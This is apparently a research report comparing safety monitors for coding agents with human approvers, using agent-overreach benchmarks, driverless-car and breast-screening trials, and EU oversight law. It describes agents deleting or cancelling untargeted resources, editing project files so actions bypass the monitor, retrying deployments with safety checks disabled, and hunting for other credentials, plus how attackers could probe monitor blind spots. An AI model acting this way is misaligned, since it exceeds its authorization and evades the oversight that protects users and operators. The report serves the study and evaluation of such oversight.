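By August, Anthropic was comparing auto mode with the average user instead, and had human data to compare with the monitor's 89% catch rate. That leaves the question about careful approval open. The drop in the monitor's miss rate from 17% to 11% isn't evidence that it improved, because the August commands were blatant, while the March ones were real mistakes by an agent trying to help.

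### Ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests whose limits were deliberately hard to work out. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or git branches. Some requests name the target exactly, while others only hint at it, for example by mentioning that a stale job "could use attention". Each request has a list of targets the agent may touch, and the simulated environment also contains similar targets that the agent may not touch.

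Claude Code attempted 253 changes, of which 142 affected something not on the list. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81% (95% interval 74 to 87%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable changes. Claude Code completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no monitor.

Of the 115 misses, 51 (44%) never reached the monitor. The simulated systems kept their records in project files such as `jobs.json`, and when the agent couldn't find the proper command for deleting something, it edited the file instead. Auto mode allows such edits without review, so it allowed all 51 that were off the list. Editing a local file on a real cluster wouldn't normally cancel anyone's job, so the simulation exaggerates this gap. But the gap is real for some teams, because they control live systems through project files.

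The monitor reviewed the other 160 actions and still missed 64 of the 91 that overreached (70%). It blocked 30% of the overreaching actions and 32% of the acceptable ones, so its d′ was about zero. When a request concerned production systems, auto mode blocked more of both kinds. Its miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, and its false-block rate rose from 9% to 35%. The word "production" shifted the monitor's threshold, much as a change in the prevalence of threats shifts an airport screener's.

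Ji and colleagues don't consider their 81% comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose requests near the edge of what the user had authorized. They describe their labels as objective because each one mechanically applies the limits in the request. This is hard to accept for a quarter of the requests, in which the researchers dropped the word "my", so that the user asks about "the stale jobs" for a range of tickets, but left the list of permitted targets unchanged. Cancelling a colleague's stale job still counts as overreach, though nothing in the request rules it out.

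### Rules the monitor was never shown

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues gave the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code the same 128 requests. The d′ values below are calculated from the study's counts.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach approved | 13 of 24 (54%) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| Authorized actions blocked | 19 of 52 (37%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
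| d′ | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

Readers can't use the table to rank the products, because each monitor judged only its own agent's actions. Claude Code's percentage also varies between runs. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions, its monitor missed 10 one time and 16 another.

None of the three monitors blocked overreach detectably more often than authorized work. Of the 143 overreaching actions, 132 broke rules that nobody had written down, so even a better monitor could not have recognized those 132 as forbidden. Stronger models from the same companies missed 82 of Codex's 84 overreaching actions and 26 of Qwen Code's 35, slightly more than the default models did. Showing nine different models the output of earlier commands didn't lower their combined miss rate, which went from 58% to 62%.

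The researchers then added one statement of the missing rule to each request and resubmitted the same recorded actions. For a request to delete old files, the statement might limit the agent to files that were in the development environment, belonged to a user called alex, and belonged to one component.

| | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rule stated |
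|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Misses and false alarms both fell, which a change of threshold alone can't achieve. The monitors' d′ rose from about zero to between 2.5 and 3.5. Many of the original misses occurred because the benchmark hadn't stated its rules.

Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, found a similar result in tests of twelve small models that check actions against a written policy. All twelve caught more violations and raised fewer false alarms when the policy spelled out its boundaries. One model's detection rate rose from 86% to 98.5%, and its false alarm rate fell from 1.1% to 0.4%.

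The improved rates are probably close to a best case because Yang and colleagues took the statements from the answer key, so each one was complete and correct. The 8% for Claude Code comes from only 2 misses in 24 cases, with an interval from 2% to 26%.

Users can already state such rules. Anthropic's monitor treats a user's "don't push" as a reason to block, though the rule is lost if Claude Code later shortens a long conversation and drops that message. But users may not write the right rules. In Yan's experiment, people who could set rules in advance mostly chose to have the assistant ask them each time.

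Stating the rule also changed what the agents tried to do. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the statements added, they attempted no forbidden actions in 384 runs. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found the same effect in reverse when they deleted the description of what the user had authorized, which raised Claude Code's rate of overreach from 0% to 17.1%.

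This makes monitors hard to test. When the request states the rules, the agent follows them and the monitor has almost nothing to catch, but without stated rules the monitor can't fairly be expected to know what to block. Yang and colleagues got around this by replaying actions recorded under the vague requests and pairing them with clear rules. This works as a test, but agents may rarely disobey clear rules in practice.

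### Misses that remained

Some of the remaining misses occurred because the models lacked information. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a model that knows users may cancel only their own jobs also needs to know who owns that one. Given the rules but not the command output, the nine models missed 60% of the forbidden job cancellations, compared with 4% when they could also read the output. Hiding command output from a monitor, as Anthropic does, can therefore make it miss more forbidden actions, though it also keeps out text that an attacker could have written.

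In one run with the rules stated, Codex's monitor, Auto-review, rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and it approved 16 of them. Its explanations mostly mentioned that the action was small or reversible. The benchmark counts these approvals as misses. OpenAI might not, because it built Auto-review to stop serious or hard-to-reverse harm, and deleting a colleague's recoverable file may not qualify.

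Other facts never appear in the conversation. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds the program. The instructions for "clean" are in a separate file, and in one of their two example projects those instructions also delete the source code. They built 102 tasks with this kind of hidden harm, each paired with a harmless version that used the same request and command. With six existing systems, including auto mode running on a substitute model, between 35% and 94% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

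Their own system, Caper, first runs the command in a disposable copy of the workspace, then shows a model what changed. With Caper, only 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and 1% of the harmless twins were blocked. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the machine, so it cuts off the network during the trial run. Even so, the result suggests that many monitors fail on such commands because they lack evidence.

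A test can give the monitor everything it needs to decide whether an action is permitted. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 50 operations, such as issuing a refund, with four sets of paperwork, two that permit it and two that don't. A monitor that always blocks therefore gets half the cases wrong. Three security experts who read the policy and the paperwork agreed on 186 of the 200 cases. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.91, compared with 0.52 for the reviewers who labelled agent actions as risky or not in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Two of the eight monitors got all 160 test cases right.

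The same study shows how a broken monitor can have a perfect catch rate. One small model, asked to give its verdict in a structured format, blocked all 80 forbidden requests. In 58 of those cases, the software couldn't use the model's answer and counted it as a block. Only 10 of the 80 permitted requests went ahead.

### No person has judged the same actions

Neither Ji and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues showed their recorded actions to human approvers. A person checked 50 of the labels in AmPermBench and agreed with 44, but that person had the answer key.

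The design of the studies probably explains the omission. The researchers wanted to know how a monitor's decisions changed with its model, evidence and rules, and they could replay the same action as often as they liked. The requests were also scripted, so there was no real user who knew whether "the stale jobs" meant everyone's. A hired tester would have had to guess the missing rule, as the monitors did, or learn it from the researchers first.

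We therefore can't say whether a miss rate of 54% or 93% is worse than a person's. If an approver doesn't know the unstated rule either and approves 97% of prompts, they would miss about 97% of this overreach, more than any of the three monitors. The person who wrote the request could do much better, but only if the prompt shows whose job the agent is about to cancel.

When the rules were stated, the monitors missed between 8% and 26%, and an attentive approver might well miss fewer. The closest human figure comes from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where people approved 24% of unsafe requests when the user's restriction appeared at the top of the prompt. That experiment used different requests, half of them unsafe, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

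## Which human should be the standard: lessons from driverless cars and breast screening

Researchers in two other fields have had to choose whether to judge a machine against typical people or attentive ones. They compare driverless cars with human drivers, some of whom are drunk or looking at their phones, and breast-screening AI with trained radiologists.

### Two standards for a driverless car

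Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, uses two human standards. The first is the crash rate of human drivers in the areas where its cars operate. Waymo calculates this rate from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. By a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for them.

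By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The table shows crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row amounts to about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone spans reductions of roughly 85 to 99%. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate in the second row would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. An early comparison over 7.1 million miles, cited in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found 80% fewer injury crashes, so the reduction has persisted as the mileage has grown.

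Waymo can't adjust the comparison for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night, and it hasn't yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance.

The second standard is a computer model of a driver who is sober and always looking at the right part of the road. Waymo calls it NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". As Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain, the test works like this:

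1. In a simulation, another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light.
2. The model driver reacts after a delay based on data from real drivers who had their eyes on the road.
3. The model tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever result is best.
4. Waymo's software faces the same situation, and the researchers compare the collisions and serious injuries.

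The delay follows a simple formula:

$$\text{response time} = a + b \times \text{ramp-up time}$$

The ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold. Waymo can make the standard stricter by lowering *a*, which makes the model react faster. It uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, who are more likely to be badly hurt.

Before starting its driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 of these scenarios, sorted into 35 groups. The software met the requirement to do at least as well as NIEON in every group, on both collisions and serious injuries.

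No real driver is as good as NIEON, because everyone looks away sometimes and nobody can try three manoeuvres and keep the best. Even so, NIEON isn't perfect. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, it removed 84% of the risk of serious injury when it was in the role of the driver who had to react. This makes it a more useful ideal than a careful reviewer who is assumed, without data, to miss nothing. Someone could build a similar model of an approver by measuring how often people catch a dangerous command when they have demonstrably read it, and then assuming that they read every prompt.

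NIEON has no crash rate per mile, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive. Waymo therefore uses NIEON to test software before release and ordinary drivers to measure the effect afterwards. It decides whether a car is safe enough in a separate review before release, and doesn't treat fewer crashes than ordinary drivers as proof.

Insurance claims provide a standard between these two. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Compared with all drivers, the reductions were 88% and 92%.

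When a machine is that far ahead, a stricter human standard matters little. It could matter a lot for action monitors, because Claude Code's monitor is far ahead of the paid testers but might not be ahead of attentive approvers.

### A trial against two radiologists

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of this work. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that after each woman's mammogram, the hospital's image system randomly assigned it to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. Because of this randomization, the two groups of women differed only by chance. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions could not ensure this because users chose their own mode.

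In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more, but the radiologists had instructions to look at the image before turning on the marks. The radiologists knew which group they were reading for, so they rolled a die before each session to choose the group.

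The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. This number is the closest thing to a count of misses, though some of these cancers grow so fast that they may not have been visible at screening. The table combines results from the 2025 paper with the final results in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Its interval cancer counts are calculated from the published rates.

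| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms among women without cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so the rate of interval cancers with AI could be at most 1.2 times the rate without it. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below 1.2, so AI-supported reading passed.

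The trial passed narrowly, even with more than 100,000 women. It didn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, by an expert panel, calls the 12% drop nonsignificant. A margin is needed because a small trial can easily find no significant difference between a good method and a bad one. In this trial, the margin meant accepting a risk of up to about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women in return for a large saving in radiologists' time (readings fell by 44%).

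Counting both kinds, doctors found 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Randomization should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers, so most of the difference of 65 probably reflects cancers that went unnoticed in the standard group for at least two years. If those cancers were dangerous, standard reading's catch rate was lower than the table shows, but finding any that would never have caused harm was no benefit. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which fits early detection but doesn't rule out some overdiagnosis.

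The MASAI trial used mammography machines from a single manufacturer, a limit its researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). For this report, it matters more that a radiologist still read every mammogram. MASAI tested a better way to allocate human attention, and it worked with readers who were paying attention. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, a monitor also chose what people should look at, but people approved nearly half of the overreach it flagged.

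Another Swedish study, the ScreenTrustCAD trial, came closer to testing AI as a replacement for radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI plus one radiologist found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (95% interval 0.93 to 1.04). Both results met the trial's standard for non-inferiority.

### What a monitor replaces

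Waymo's crash comparison and MASAI both measure a machine against the practice it would replace. That practice was demanding in Swedish screening, where two specialists looked at every image, but it is less demanding at approval prompts, where a programmer often just presses Enter.

The argument for using the typical approver as the standard is that a company has to decide whether to replace its current approvers with a monitor. If its approval prompts stop 14% of dangerous commands and a monitor would stop 89% with a similar number of false blocks, switching prevents harm, regardless of what a more careful person might have done. Requiring the monitor to match the assumed careful reviewer, who doesn't exist, would keep the worse system in place. Waymo makes a similar argument, citing a model by the research institute RAND in which introducing driverless cars slightly safer than human drivers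 prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

However, the amount of human review a monitor replaces varies. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts switched off, so a monitor there replaces no human review. In a bank where two engineers examine every change to the payment system, it would replace people who may be very attentive. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate it uses for comparison to match the streets its cars drive on. Companies should likewise measure the people who now approve the actions they plan to hand over to a monitor. The bank, for example, should not use an average for all Claude Code users as its standard.

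### The bar is low

One objection is that almost anything can beat a person who isn't reading. The Claude Code testers missed 86.4% of dangerous commands. With MASAI's relative margin of 20%, the non-inferiority test would allow a monitor to miss up to 103.7%, so even a monitor that approved everything would pass.

A monitor that replaces typical approvers should therefore have to perform clearly better than they do. Even then, this would show only that it is an improvement. A driverless car that crashed half as often as a drunk driver would also be an improvement, but nobody would license it on that basis alone.

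The best reply is that an improvement is still worth having, and a low bar is a problem only if people mistake it for a safety standard. Waymo avoids this mistake by also applying a harder standard, NIEON, before release. For monitors, the harder standard could be the attentive approver, with stricter requirements for actions that nobody can undo, just as Waymo gives NIEON faster reactions when a pedestrian is at risk. A monitor that beat typical approvers but not attentive ones would then be suitable for routine edits, while people kept control of the production database. Anthropic already advises users to review high-stakes changes by hand, although nobody has shown that they do so attentively.

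### Better oversight as the comparison

Another objection is that software makers are comparing their monitors with people worn out by the makers' own approval prompts. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that today's agents make good oversight nearly impossible because users have to do their own work while supervising an agent that produces more text than they can read. They add that the more users rely on the agent, the less they practice the work they are supposed to check.

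They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users would then check even less.

The proposed remedies include having people record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, and having them review related actions together. Employers could plant known errors in the agent's output, as airports do with fictitious threats, and give anyone who misses an error a break or more training. They could also rotate staff and avoid letting people approve work when they benefit from the approval.

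If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the typical approver is a convenient standard for a company that sells both the prompts and the monitor, because worse prompts make the monitor look better. The standard would also change over time. If people became worse at checking agents every year, a monitor that never improved would look better each year by comparison. A record of how attentive approvers did on a fixed set of actions would not have this problem.

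The best reply is that nobody has measured the improved oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and doesn't test its remedies on approvers. Some of its evidence for declining skills comes from users' self-reports and from research on other tasks, including a study of brain activity during essay writing. Several remedies also need an employer to run them, because a programmer working alone has no colleague to rotate with and always benefits from approving the agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. Users who dislike approval prompts can often switch them off.

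Showing approvers better evidence in the prompt has already raised catch rates in one experiment. A company that could realistically introduce better oversight should therefore compare the monitor with that as well as with its current prompts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) suggests that evaluations of oversight record whether people detect problems and intervene well, how much time and mental effort this takes, and whether they recover from the damage. If redesigned prompts catch 80% of dangerous actions but take five hours a day, they might still be the better choice for a hospital or a bank.

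### Errors that repeat

The comparison so far treats every miss as equal, but a monitor running in thousands of places at once can repeat the same miss in all of them. Suppose an attacker gets the same malicious command in front of 100 people, each with the testers' 13.6% chance of refusing it. About 14 would refuse, and one of them might warn the others. A monitor with a blind spot for that command could let it through all 100 times. An attacker with access to the monitor could also test commands in private until one worked, and an average miss rate of 11% would offer little protection against that.

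People have shared blind spots too. Most players of Wauters's game approved the same disguised script, and most code reviewers overlooked the same unchecked negative number. Fraudsters have long tested which emails fool people. Monitors also vary somewhat from one run to the next, though that variation would help an attacker who can keep trying.

The monitor's main advantage here is that its maker can fix a blind spot for every user with one update, while 100 people would each have to learn to correct it. But somebody has to discover the blind spot first, which is harder when nobody is looking at the commands. So a company that relies on a monitor still needs people to check a sample of the commands the monitor allows.

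This objection is a good reason not to rely on an average, which can hide large differences. Waymo reports that its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes. The requirement to match NIEON in each of 35 groups keeps good results in one group from hiding bad results in another. Even a large library is incomplete, though. When Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions that followed a test driver taking over from the software, a quarter were of kinds that its library didn't cover.

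Comparing a monitor's misses with people's for each type of action would reveal some of its blind spots, and testing it with deliberate attacks would reveal others. Neither test would measure how much worse it is for 1,000 companies to lose their data on the same day than on 1,000 different days. It could be much worse if the companies share a supplier or a backup service, and the typical approver's higher miss rate might then be less dangerous than it looks.

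### Somebody to hold responsible

A person who approves a disastrous command can explain the decision, apologize or lose their job, and a monitor can't. Someone might accept a higher miss rate from a human approver so that a person is accountable for the result.

However, approving an action doesn't always make someone meaningfully responsible for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to people's reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A programmer who approves `python3 setup.py` without being able to see what the script does can stop it but doesn't understand it. Blaming the programmer would give the company someone to punish but wouldn't make the next mistake less likely.

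When a monitor is used, there are still people to hold responsible, including those who built it, those who chose to deploy it, and those who decided which files the agent could reach. Someone injured by a driverless car has no driver to blame but can make a claim against the company. Insurers have used such claims to measure how safe the cars are.

Responsibility might make approvers more careful, and small bonuses did reduce careless clicking in the experiment by Busse and colleagues. If responsibility does help, approvers who know they are accountable should have a higher catch rate. Some decisions may still need a named person for moral or legal reasons, even if a monitor makes fewer mistakes. That person should have enough information to understand the decision and enough time to refuse, which limits how many such decisions anyone can make in a day.

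### What European law asks of overseers

The oversight requirement in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies only to high-risk AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring or policing. An ordinary coding agent doesn't fall under it merely because it can delete files. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee such systems effectively while they are in use. Providers must supply the system in a way that enables the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

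- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop it safely.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for systems in the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

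Article 14 says that oversight should aim to prevent or minimize risks, but it sets no accuracy level or maximum miss rate for overseers and doesn't specify whether to compare them with typical people or attentive ones. A regulator could still conclude that an overseer who approves nearly everything is ineffective, but would have to choose the threshold. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests are hard to apply to this requirement.

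The duty concerning automation bias is especially hard to check because someone can be aware of the bias and still approve a bad action. Experienced programmers likewise missed many security flaws even when they knew to look for them. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticizes the law for focusing on providers, which leaves it poorly equipped to deal with causes such as the system's design and the conditions of its use. For example, an employer could still give each overseer 500 decisions an hour even if the provider's manual warned about over-reliance.

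For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This resembles the double reading of mammograms, but the law sets no miss rate for the pair either. In MASAI's standard group, where two radiologists read each image, screening missed about 26% of the cancers that doctors eventually found.

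## How to run a fair comparison between a monitor and human approvers

Suppose a company's coding agents propose 10,000 actions that need approval, and 10 of them are dangerous. The table shows how many of the 10 would go ahead, on average, under four arrangements.

| Who checks | Miss rate | Dangerous actions that go ahead | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 10 | By definition |
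| Typical approver | 86.4% | 8.6 | Paid testers, August 2026 |
| Attentive approver | 20% | 2.0 | Assumed |
| Monitor | 11.0% | 1.1 | Same commands as the testers |

The 20% is a guess, because nobody has tested attentive approvers on these commands. People who knew what to look for missed 12% of the obviously destructive commands in Wauters's game and 46% of the flaws in a code-review experiment, so almost any figure in between would be defensible. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which tests designs for approval prompts, also had no data on people. It simulated them instead, for example with a careless approver who approves without reading 30% of the time, and it labels all such rates as assumptions. The result in the table above depends on the guess, since an attentive approver who missed fewer than 11% would beat the monitor.

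A company could replace the guess with a measurement, and check the other rates on its own work, by following these steps:

1. Choose the approvers the monitor would replace, and a second group who will work under good conditions.
2. Collect real actions from the agents' ordinary work, and prepare seeded tests to place among them.
3. Write down which actions should be stopped, and label the actions by those rules without looking at anyone's answers.
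4. Decide how much worse than people the monitor may be, and calculate how many dangerous actions the test needs.
5. Give the people and the monitor the same actions, and record how many prompts each person has already answered.
6. Report miss rates and false-block rates for each level of severity.
7. Compare the total harm under each arrangement, including what happens after a block.

### Choosing the people

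The employees who answer the prompts now should be randomly assigned to a typical group or an attentive group, so that a difference between the groups reflects their working conditions and not their skill. The typical group should work on their own projects at their usual pace. The attentive group should work in short sessions, with no coding of their own to finish, and should know that some requests may be dangerous.

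*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) gives general advice for comparing people with AI. It recommends recruiting people with the right level of expertise from outside the research team, running a small pilot and presenting the items in random order. For online studies, it also recommends attention checks to screen out careless participants. These checks are sensible for the attentive group, but in the typical group they would remove the people whose inattention the study is meant to measure. The advice to avoid tiring people unnecessarily has the same problem, though Cowley and colleagues accept that fatigue is sometimes what a researcher wants to study.

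Published human baselines often omit the conditions people worked under. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited reports on 101 benchmarks for AI models that interpret images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one stated a time limit. Without a stated time limit, a baseline for approvers could be impossible to interpret, because deciding in six seconds is a very different task from deciding in five minutes.

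*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI's. Anthropic's August announcement meets part of this standard by giving the number of testers and stating that a research vendor supplied them, but it calls them "professional testers" without saying how much experience they had with shell commands or coding agents.

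The study also needs sessions with no approver or monitor, run in disposable copies of the company's systems. Some dangerous commands fail on their own, perhaps because the agent lacks the necessary access. If 4 of the 10 would have failed anyway, an approver or monitor can prevent at most 6 accidents, and crediting either with all 10 exaggerates its value. Unchecked sessions are also the right comparison for employees who have switched their prompts off.

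### Finding enough dangerous actions

Real work produces many acceptable actions for measuring false blocks, but few dangerous ones. Anthropic's March test had only 52 real cases of overreach because each one required Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to capture and label it. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a programmer who answers 100 prompts a day sees a dangerous one about every two working weeks.

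Seeded tests can make up for the shortage if they resemble real accidents. Anthropic's incident log contains suitable examples. In one case, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. In another, a deployment failed a safety check and the agent tried again with the check switched off. The company would rewrite such cases to fit each session.

Adding one seeded test per 1,000 prompts would increase the number of dangerous-looking actions in the example from 10 to about 20. This would raise a typical approver's catch rate only from 13.6% to about 16%, according to the logarithmic estimate from the airport research. A study that made half the actions dangerous would raise the catch rate far more.

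### Labels that both sides could have predicted

If the approvers and the monitor aren't told the rules for what is authorized, the study mostly measures which of them guesses the rules better. Before inspecting their results, Yang and colleagues wrote eight statements of what users had authorized. They then confirmed that these statements, together with the users' requests, reproduced the correct label for all 389 combinations of request and target they had observed. A company could run the same check on its own rules, then include them in both the approvers' instructions and the monitor's. If two people who apply the rules independently still disagree about an action, the study should report that action separately.

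The label also has to specify what kind of permission it refers to. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan recorded separately whether the task required an action and whether the participant wanted the assistant to ask first. Someone can reasonably want to be asked before the assistant books a ride that the task plainly requires. If they then refuse the ride, the refusal is a false block when the label is based on what the task required, but a legitimate choice when it is based on whether they wanted to be asked.

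Labelling all 10,000 actions at a minute each would take about 167 hours. If the only question is who misses more, the labellers can check only the actions on which the approver and the monitor disagreed, because an action that both allowed or both refused can't favour either. A typical approver who refuses 3% of prompts and a monitor with Anthropic's published false-block rate of 0.4% would disagree on at most about 350 of the 10,000 actions.

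The shortcut doesn't give either side's miss rate, because it doesn't count the dangerous actions that both sides allowed. At the August rates, about one of the 10 dangerous actions would be among the roughly 9,700 actions that both allowed. Checking a random 500 of those would have about a 5% chance of finding it. Seeded tests avoid this problem because their labels are known from the start.

### The same actions, with the usual evidence

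For each action, the software would record the person's answer and run the monitor without showing the person its verdict. The typical and attentive groups must contain different people, because anyone who had been warned would still remember the warning when tested as a typical approver. The monitor can judge every action that either group saw.

The main comparison should give the monitor and the human approvers the same actions but let each side keep the information it would have at work, because the company is choosing between the two as they would actually operate. Approvers would keep their memory of what the request meant, and the monitor would keep its record of the conversation. Repeating the test with identical information for both sides could then help explain a difference in results.

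Gaube and colleagues suggest a way to find out why people miss dangerous actions. An overseer must have the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. After a session, researchers could ask people who approved a seeded action what the prompt said. If they can't remember the command, they probably didn't read it, and fewer prompts might help. If they remember it but thought it was safe, they need training or a prompt that explains the consequences.

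The researchers should choose the position of each seeded test at random beforehand, for example the 5th, 50th or 150th prompt. The August testers' catch rate fell during their sessions, so a study with all its tests near the start would overstate the human approvers' catch rate. Comparing each person's late answers with their own early ones would show how much attention fades, even if careless people reach more of the late tests.

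### Separating skill from strictness

Langer and colleagues propose measuring sensitivity separately from the threshold, which could reverse the ranking in the example. Suppose the attentive approver, who catches 80% of dangerous actions, wrongly refuses 2% of acceptable ones. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of 2.9. The monitor, which catches 89%, has a d′ of 3.9 if it wrongly blocks 0.4% of acceptable actions. Its d′ is only 2.5 if it wrongly blocks 10%, which is roughly the rate Yang and colleagues found on one set of authorized actions. At the 10% rate, the monitor catches more dangerous actions because it refuses more actions overall, and the person is better at telling the two kinds apart.

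The study can settle this by asking the attentive group to answer each request and also rate how suspicious it looks, say from 1 to 5. The researchers can then calculate what the group's catch rate would have been at a stricter or laxer threshold, and compare that rate with the monitor's at the same false-block rate. The typical group should not give ratings, because rating every request would make people read more carefully than they normally do.

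### Fixing the margin beforehand

A company may accept a monitor that is slightly worse than attentive people because it saves so much time. The company has to state how much worse it will accept, called the non-inferiority margin, before it sees the results. Otherwise, it can choose a margin that the monitor happens to meet. In Yan's experiment, 94.1% of required actions went ahead when people approved each one, compared with 96.9% when a monitor handled some of the approvals. Yan did not claim the two arrangements were equivalent on this measure, because the study plan had not set a margin.

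When the monitor is compared with attentive approvers, a margin of five percentage points would mean accepting up to one extra miss per 20,000 actions in the example. That may be fine for actions that affect files the company can restore from a backup. For actions that wipe a customer database, the company might accept no margin and keep human review unless the monitor proves better. When the monitor is compared with typical approvers, the company could instead require it to miss at most half as many dangerous actions as they do.

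The comparison should also limit false blocks, or a monitor could pass simply by blocking more actions. In the example, which has 9,990 acceptable actions, each additional percentage point in the false-block rate adds about 100 interruptions.

### The paired test

Because both sides judge the same actions, the right statistical test is McNemar's, which uses only their disagreements. Let *b* be the number of dangerous actions that only the monitor stopped and *c* the number that only the person stopped. Then

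$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

If the two were equally good, *z* would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. The August experiment had 800 disagreements in the monitor's favour and 6 in the testers', which gives a *z* of 28.

This formula is unreliable when there are only a handful of disagreements, but the exact probabilities are easy to calculate because each disagreement between equally good judges is like a coin toss. If the monitor wins all five disagreements, the two-sided p-value is 2 × 1/32, or 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that this exact test is too cautious. They recommend a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed result (here 1/32) and gives 0.031. The mid-p version never produced more than 5% false positives in the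 9,595 scenarios they examined.

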